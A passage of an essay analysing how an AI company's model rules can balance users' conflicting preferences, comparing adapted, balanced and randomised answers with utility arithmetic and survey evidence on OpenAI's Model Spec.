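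Eight of the twelve rules are in the first three rows, where sharing is fairly easy, but this count understates the problem. Participants already agreed with OpenAI about several of the easy rules, such as expressing uncertainty and not overstepping, while sexual content and political targeting are in the last two rows. The sample also contains only rules that OpenAI was willing to ask about.

According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026 so that the model can adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. This is a better partition than a division of land or money. If Alice gets a warm assistant and Bob a blunt one, neither gives anything up, so both gain over a lottery even if they are risk-neutral. The company still has to choose a default for everyone who never changes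 the settings.

People can also disagree with their own earlier wishes. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example in which a user asks ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later asks for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they say yes. thezvi would let users bind themselves more firmly. The person who wants the cake now has little reason to honour the earlier agreement, just as the winner of a draw has little reason to honour a compromise made before it.

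The proof for a divisible stock applies directly to computing time, but none of the twelve rules divides computing time among users. OpenAI's newer examples are about budgets within one user's task. For instance, before booking a business trip to London, ChatGPT should propose limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, and it must then keep to them even if exceeding them would serve the user better.

Some limits apply to every user only because the company can't yet tell its users apart. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. If a company can reliably recognize adults, it could replace a general ban on erotica with a setting that lets each adult choose whether to allow it, and keep the ban for teenagers. A ban on helping with biological weapons can't vary by user in this way, because one exception could harm everyone.

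**Third parties.** One of the prompts in *CoVal* comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The manager and the assistant could easily agree on an answer, but the women who would miss out on the jobs aren't in the conversation. The participants mostly sided with the women. On average, they rated helping the manager within the law negatively and a warning about the legal risks positively.

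OpenAI's decision on political content resembles a hybrid policy. Campaigners can get persuasive material for a broad audience, and voters get some protection from messages aimed at them individually. The *Political campaigning restrictions* apply to all users and prohibit individualized campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one. Campaigners who want to target individual voters lose something they value, but considering only users' interests would leave out those of the voters.

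The October 2026 version has more everyday cases. If a user who mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write an email changing the restaurant for a meal with colleagues, the email should mention only dietary restrictions. When an airline waives a $150 change fee only for bereaved travellers, ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family, even if the user has told it to get the fee waived by any means.

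However, OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets this, though he reports a Claude model's view that it makes no practical difference. Side effects often fall on people other than the user, so in principle users shouldn't be able to make this decision alone.

### Three kinds of pluralism

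When people disagree about the right answer to a question, a model can present the range of reasonable views, adapt its answer to the user, or give different answers at random, in proportion to how many people hold each view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls these three ways of responding Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. (The Overton window is the range of opinions the public considers acceptable.) In the terms used for Alice and Bob, they are a mixture, a partition and a lottery.

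Suppose 70% of users prefer one answer and 30% prefer another. Each user values their preferred answer at 1, the other at 0, and a balanced answer at 0.6. Users care only about the answers they receive.

| Approach | Value to a user in the majority | Value to a user in the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced answer for everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer adapted to each user | 1 | 1 |
| Answer drawn at random, 70% to 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

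Adapting is best for both groups, and the lottery seems wasteful because it often gives people someone else's preferred answer in a private conversation. The balanced answer is better than the lottery for the minority but not for the majority. Like a compromise at (0.9, 0.3), it lies above the line of lotteries but isn't better for both groups than every lottery on that line.

The ranking can change if users care about what other people hear. If each user loses 0.5 when the model tells the other camp that its view is right, adapted answers are worth only 0.5 to everyone, less than the balanced answer. Adaptation is also a poor way to handle facts, because a user who believes a conspiracy theory may be pleased to hear that it is true.

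OpenAI's new rules make a mixture the default but let users choose a partition. In one example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. ChatGPT should give the arguments of both supporters and critics. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer from their politics that they want one. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully follow the rules.

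### How well the three work

Hitzig and colleagues provide some evidence on mixtures, though they didn't set out to compare the three approaches. They asked participants to rate criteria for a good answer to each prompt and to suggest their own. After removing unusable entries, they had 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each. They then cut each list to at most four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict.

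It was fairly easy to satisfy the participants with a single answer about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They wanted evidence from real trials, and arguments on both sides so that users could reach their own conclusions. A balanced answer is close to what most of them wanted, so it is worth much more than half as much to them as their favourite answer.

A prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal was harder. One criterion ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another required relevant Islamic context. The short list included neither criterion, but it did include the effects on gender equality, which some participants would have left out. Even a mixture therefore suits some participants better than others, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their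 participants.

In a test with 982 participants and new responses to 140 prompts, individual participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. So one set of criteria can describe a crowd fairly well but only weakly predict what any one member wants, which is a reason to let users adjust the answers.

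The short lists ranked pairs of responses the same way as the full lists about 90% of the time, which suggests that a few compatible criteria can keep most of what the crowd cares about. The full lists were also impractical, because an answer that met every criterion would be far too long. Since space in an answer is limited, a view held by few people may get one sentence or none.

A mixture also requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. If Alice thinks a view deserves a fair hearing and Bob thinks it is dangerous nonsense, presenting the range of reasonable views doesn't settle their dispute, because they disagree about what belongs in the range. This may be why criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas where participants disagreed with OpenAI's rules, even though they largely supported objectivity.

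For partitions, the coffee-rating tests by Brodkey and colleagues are encouraging, but a person who drinks bad coffee doesn't affect anyone else's vote.

The evidence on lotteries is less favourable. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated that a random dictatorship over chatbot responses lost a quarter of attainable welfare. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that ordinary training makes a model's answers less like the spread of opinion in the population. This is consistent with how strong training on pooled preferences can make a model give the answer preferred by a 60% majority nearly every time. A company that wanted proportional answers would have to train for them.

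### Many small lotteries

Holding a separate lottery for each answer is still far less risky than holding one lottery for control of the whole assistant. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about 100 equally important decisions, and each person's utility is the square root of the share of decisions that they win. If one fair coin toss settles all 100, each expects a utility of 0.5. If they toss a separate coin for each decision, Alice will probably win between 40 and 60 of them, which would give her a utility between 0.63 and 0.77. Her average utility is about 0.706, compared with 0.707 if she were guaranteed half the decisions.

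| Number of independent, equal draws | Expected utility |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.697 |
| 100 | 0.706 |
| A guaranteed half | 0.707 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few draws. Two draws give half the possible gain, because they cut Alice's chance of losing everything from a half to a quarter.

Small draws help a minority proportionally even more. If Alice has only a 10% chance of winning each draw, a single draw for everything is worth 0.1 to her. A hundred separate draws are worth about 0.31, close to the 0.316 she would get from a guaranteed tenth.

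Alice and Bob could do slightly better by taking turns, which gives each of them exactly half. But somebody would have to record whose turn it was, which becomes difficult with thousands of parties and decisions of different sizes. A model that already picks its words partly at random could run small lotteries without a record.

All of this depends on Alice caring about her total share. If her utility simply adds up across decisions, 100 draws are worth no more to her than one.

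The advantage also shrinks when the decisions are correlated. Suppose the 100 decisions fall into four topics, and whoever wins one decision in a topic wins them all. Then there are only four draws, worth 0.669. If the same side wins all 100 decisions, there is only one draw, worth 0.5. Such correlation is a realistic worry because one trained model answers everyone, and a political slant acquired in training could affect its answers on many subjects at once.

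Unequal stakes have a similar effect. If one decision makes up 90% of what Alice and Bob care about, and the other 99 share the remaining 10%, tossing a separate coin for each decision is worth about 0.60 to each of them, less than the 0.63 they get if the loser of the large decision gets all the small ones. A user who mostly wants help with emails but cares deeply about what the assistant tells people about abortion is in this position, because no amount of help with emails will make up for losing the decision about abortion.

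Sharing out decisions fails most seriously when a rule is fixed once for everyone. If OpenAI drew lots between Alice's version of the Model Spec and Bob's, a single draw would decide which version governed millions of conversations. Drawing separately for each rule could reduce the risk, but the resulting document might contradict itself if Alice's rule required the model to state moral objections and Bob's required it to leave them out.

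Regular revisions also mean that each draw decides less. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec an evolving document, and the company published new versions in August and October 2026. If Alice and Bob drew again for each of ten versions that lasted equally long, the draws would be worth 0.697 to each of them, almost as much as taking turns. But this works only for rules whose effects end when the rule does. If one version let the model help somebody make a biological weapon, the next version couldn't undo the harm.
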